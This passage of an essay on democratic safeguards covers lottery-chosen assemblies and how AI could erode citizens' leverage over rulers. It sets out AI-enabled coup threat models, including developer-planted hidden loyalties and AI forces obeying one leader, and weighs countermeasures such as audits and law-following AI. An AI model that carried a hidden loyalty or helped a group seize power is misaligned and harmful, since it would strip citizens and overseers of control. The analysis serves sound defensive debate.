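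A lottery can also treat people equally. In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing an elected legislature with about twenty assemblies, each responsible for one subject, such as transport or health. Each assembly would have 300 citizens drawn by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced each year. Members would hear from experts, consult the public and then make law. Guerrero argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so wealthy interests can capture those politicians. Members drawn by lot would not have to fund campaigns or win re-election.

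People chosen by lottery would also resemble the public much more closely than politicians do. If 5 per cent of the population uses a wheelchair, an assembly of 300 would have about 15 members who do. Such an assembly would probably want much of what the public wants, so selection by lottery can keep it responsive without the threat of dismissal.

But an equal chance of serving doesn't give people equal power. Twenty assemblies would take in 2,000 people a year, or 100,000 over a fifty-year adult life. In a country with 50 million adults, each person would have about one chance in 500 of ever serving. The other 499 would have no formal say in any law and couldn't dismiss the people who did. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the rest of the public would have to defer blindly to the assembly. Its members may have started out with the same opinions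 as everyone else, but after months of study they will have changed their minds, and the rest of the public won't have.

Hélène Landemore, who defends ordinary people's collective judgment against rule by experts, proposes in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies be drawn by lot but stay open to everyone else, who could send in ideas and force a referendum on laws they disliked. In Ireland, for example, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But a referendum gives everyone an equal vote again, so Landemore's system supports doing without politicians more than it supports doing without voting.

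Existing assemblies have also depended on elected governments to carry out what they propose. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, and the law that followed weakened many of the others. An unelected ruler could ignore an assembly even more easily, since its members would go home after a few months and voters couldn't punish him.

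Often only a few per cent of the people invited agree to take part. Organisers can correct for age or education when they choose among the volunteers, but not for whatever made those people willing to take part. Organisers can also influence the result by choosing which experts speak, and they may soon choose the AI system that summarises the evidence. An authority that controlled the briefing could get the decision it wanted even if a fair lottery picked the members.

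### When rulers stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and fuller version of Dean Ball's warning that machines could free governments from needing soldiers, officials and taxpayers. It argues that rulers' need for people has done more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. That need gives people leverage, and elections provide an easy and regular way to use it. If AI systems did the work instead, people could lose their leverage without anyone attacking democracy or any machine rebelling.

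Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's work. A month-long general strike would cost it about $6.7 billion. If the strikers' demands would cost $3 billion, the government has reason to give in. Now suppose AI systems produce most of the country's income, so that only $8 billion of the government's yearly revenue depends on people's work. The same strike would cost the government less than $0.7 billion, and it could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

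Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Autonomous weapons could weaken this safeguard, because a ruler might be able to clear a square with ten technicians, each chosen for loyalty, instead of 10,000 soldiers whose relatives may be in the crowd.

Some people see the replacement of officials as an advantage. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* discusses the US Department of Government Efficiency, which the businessman Elon Musk unofficially led in 2025. Anyone who thinks a bureaucracy should carry out the leader's programme, and that human-level AI is close, may naturally see AI as the way to achieve this. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* describes Musk's vision as more about consolidating power than helping the public,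 but adds that a different administration could use the same technology well. Replacing officials with obedient AI lets an elected leader carry out a programme faster, but it also removes the people who might have refused an illegal order to cancel the next election.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison and urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf monarchies. Both spend heavily on their citizens, even though their rulers don't have to face elections. These examples suggest that people without leverage may live comfortably,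 but only as long as their rulers choose.

The economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once the rich no longer depend on other people's work, they will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could give the state overwhelming power over citizens, or could strengthen companies and other groups so much that the state loses its authority. In the latter case, even a perfectly responsive government would be unable to deliver what people asked for.

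### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also take power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Developers could give widely used systems a loyalty to somebody that stays hidden until that person needs it. Or one company or agency could keep for itself AI far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

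One set of proposals would have developers make AI systems follow the law rather than any one person's orders, and have independent teams test the systems for hidden loyalties. Several bodies would also have access to the most capable systems, so that none could get far ahead of the others. These precautions would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse an order. A military AI that would not fire on parliament, whoever gave the order, might even be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to write the rules about which orders are illegal, and whoever controls the AI's training could change them.

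This danger exists in democracies too, where an elected leader could carry out the coup. But a country with elections has opposition politicians, who would be the first to lose from a coup and so have a strong reason to demand the tests. An unelected government has less reason to make its AI systems independent of its orders, because it would give up control for a protection it doesn't want.

### Can people keep their influence without leverage?

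The comparison with oil may be too pessimistic. Norway found its oil after becoming a stable democracy, and it has remained one. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found that greater reliance on oil or minerals did not generally lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) answered that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had controlled. If timing matters, countries that have strong democratic institutions before AI replaces most workers may well keep them. But the comparison could also be too optimistic, because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, and a state with advanced AI might not.

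Dependence on people also doesn't always make rulers kind. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as a response to the state's need for educated citizens. They cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who argues that many governments expanded primary schooling after rebellions to teach obedience. A ruler who needs people can try to please or subdue them, and would have less reason to do either if he stopped needing them.

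Pensioners are a more encouraging case. They do little paid work and rarely fight in wars, yet elected governments spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote in large numbers. Votes can therefore protect people who have little economic leverage of their own. But pensioners also have the support of workers, who love them and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, those supporters would have no economic leverage either.

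AI could also give people new kinds of leverage. Citizens with capable AI assistants could read every budget and organise opposition more easily than any past movement. They could also own shares in AI companies and receive income from them in place of wages. But shares protect their owners only if the state respects property, and a government that controlled an automated army could confiscate them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough, because the designers will be under pressure to replace people.

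A more serious reply is that this argument applies to elections as much as to the alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep voting while their votes matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft the laws and even tell them what the law is. Przeworski's account of why losers obey election results also supports this reply, because he notes that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once fighting becomes professional and technical and physical force no longer depends on numbers. If one side has the machines, a 60 per cent vote share is a poor guide to who would win.

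So elections would not fully protect people against the loss of leverage, but they would still leave people better placed than an unelected government would. Much of the responsiveness that researchers have found in China seems to come from officials' fear of protest or of their superiors, and a secure leadership with automated police would have less reason to fear protest or to supervise its officials. Elected politicians would still have a reason to respond to people, because rivals want their jobs, as long as whoever controls the machines accepts the election result. Voters can also use the leverage they have now, while governments still need them, to demand controls on automated weapons and a public share in the income from AI.

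The table lists the most promising substitutes for each safeguard and what they would still depend on.

| Safeguard | Substitute | What the substitute depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal without violence | Recall votes, expiry dates, a power to shut down an AI system | Secret petitions, armed forces that accept the result, and a replacement that is ready to take over |
| A binding promise to stay responsive | A constitution, or an AI system with a fixed goal | Judges whom officials obey, and a way to correct the system that the ruler can't use to break the promise |
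| Exposure of failure | Audits, courts and a right to contest decisions | Auditors and judges whom the ruler can't dismiss, and freedom to publish what they find |
| Equal weight for each person | Assemblies drawn by lot | A fair draw, honest briefing, and a government that has to act on the result |
| Leverage over rulers | Public ownership of AI income, and AI systems that refuse illegal orders | Property rights that the state respects, and control of the machines that no single group holds |
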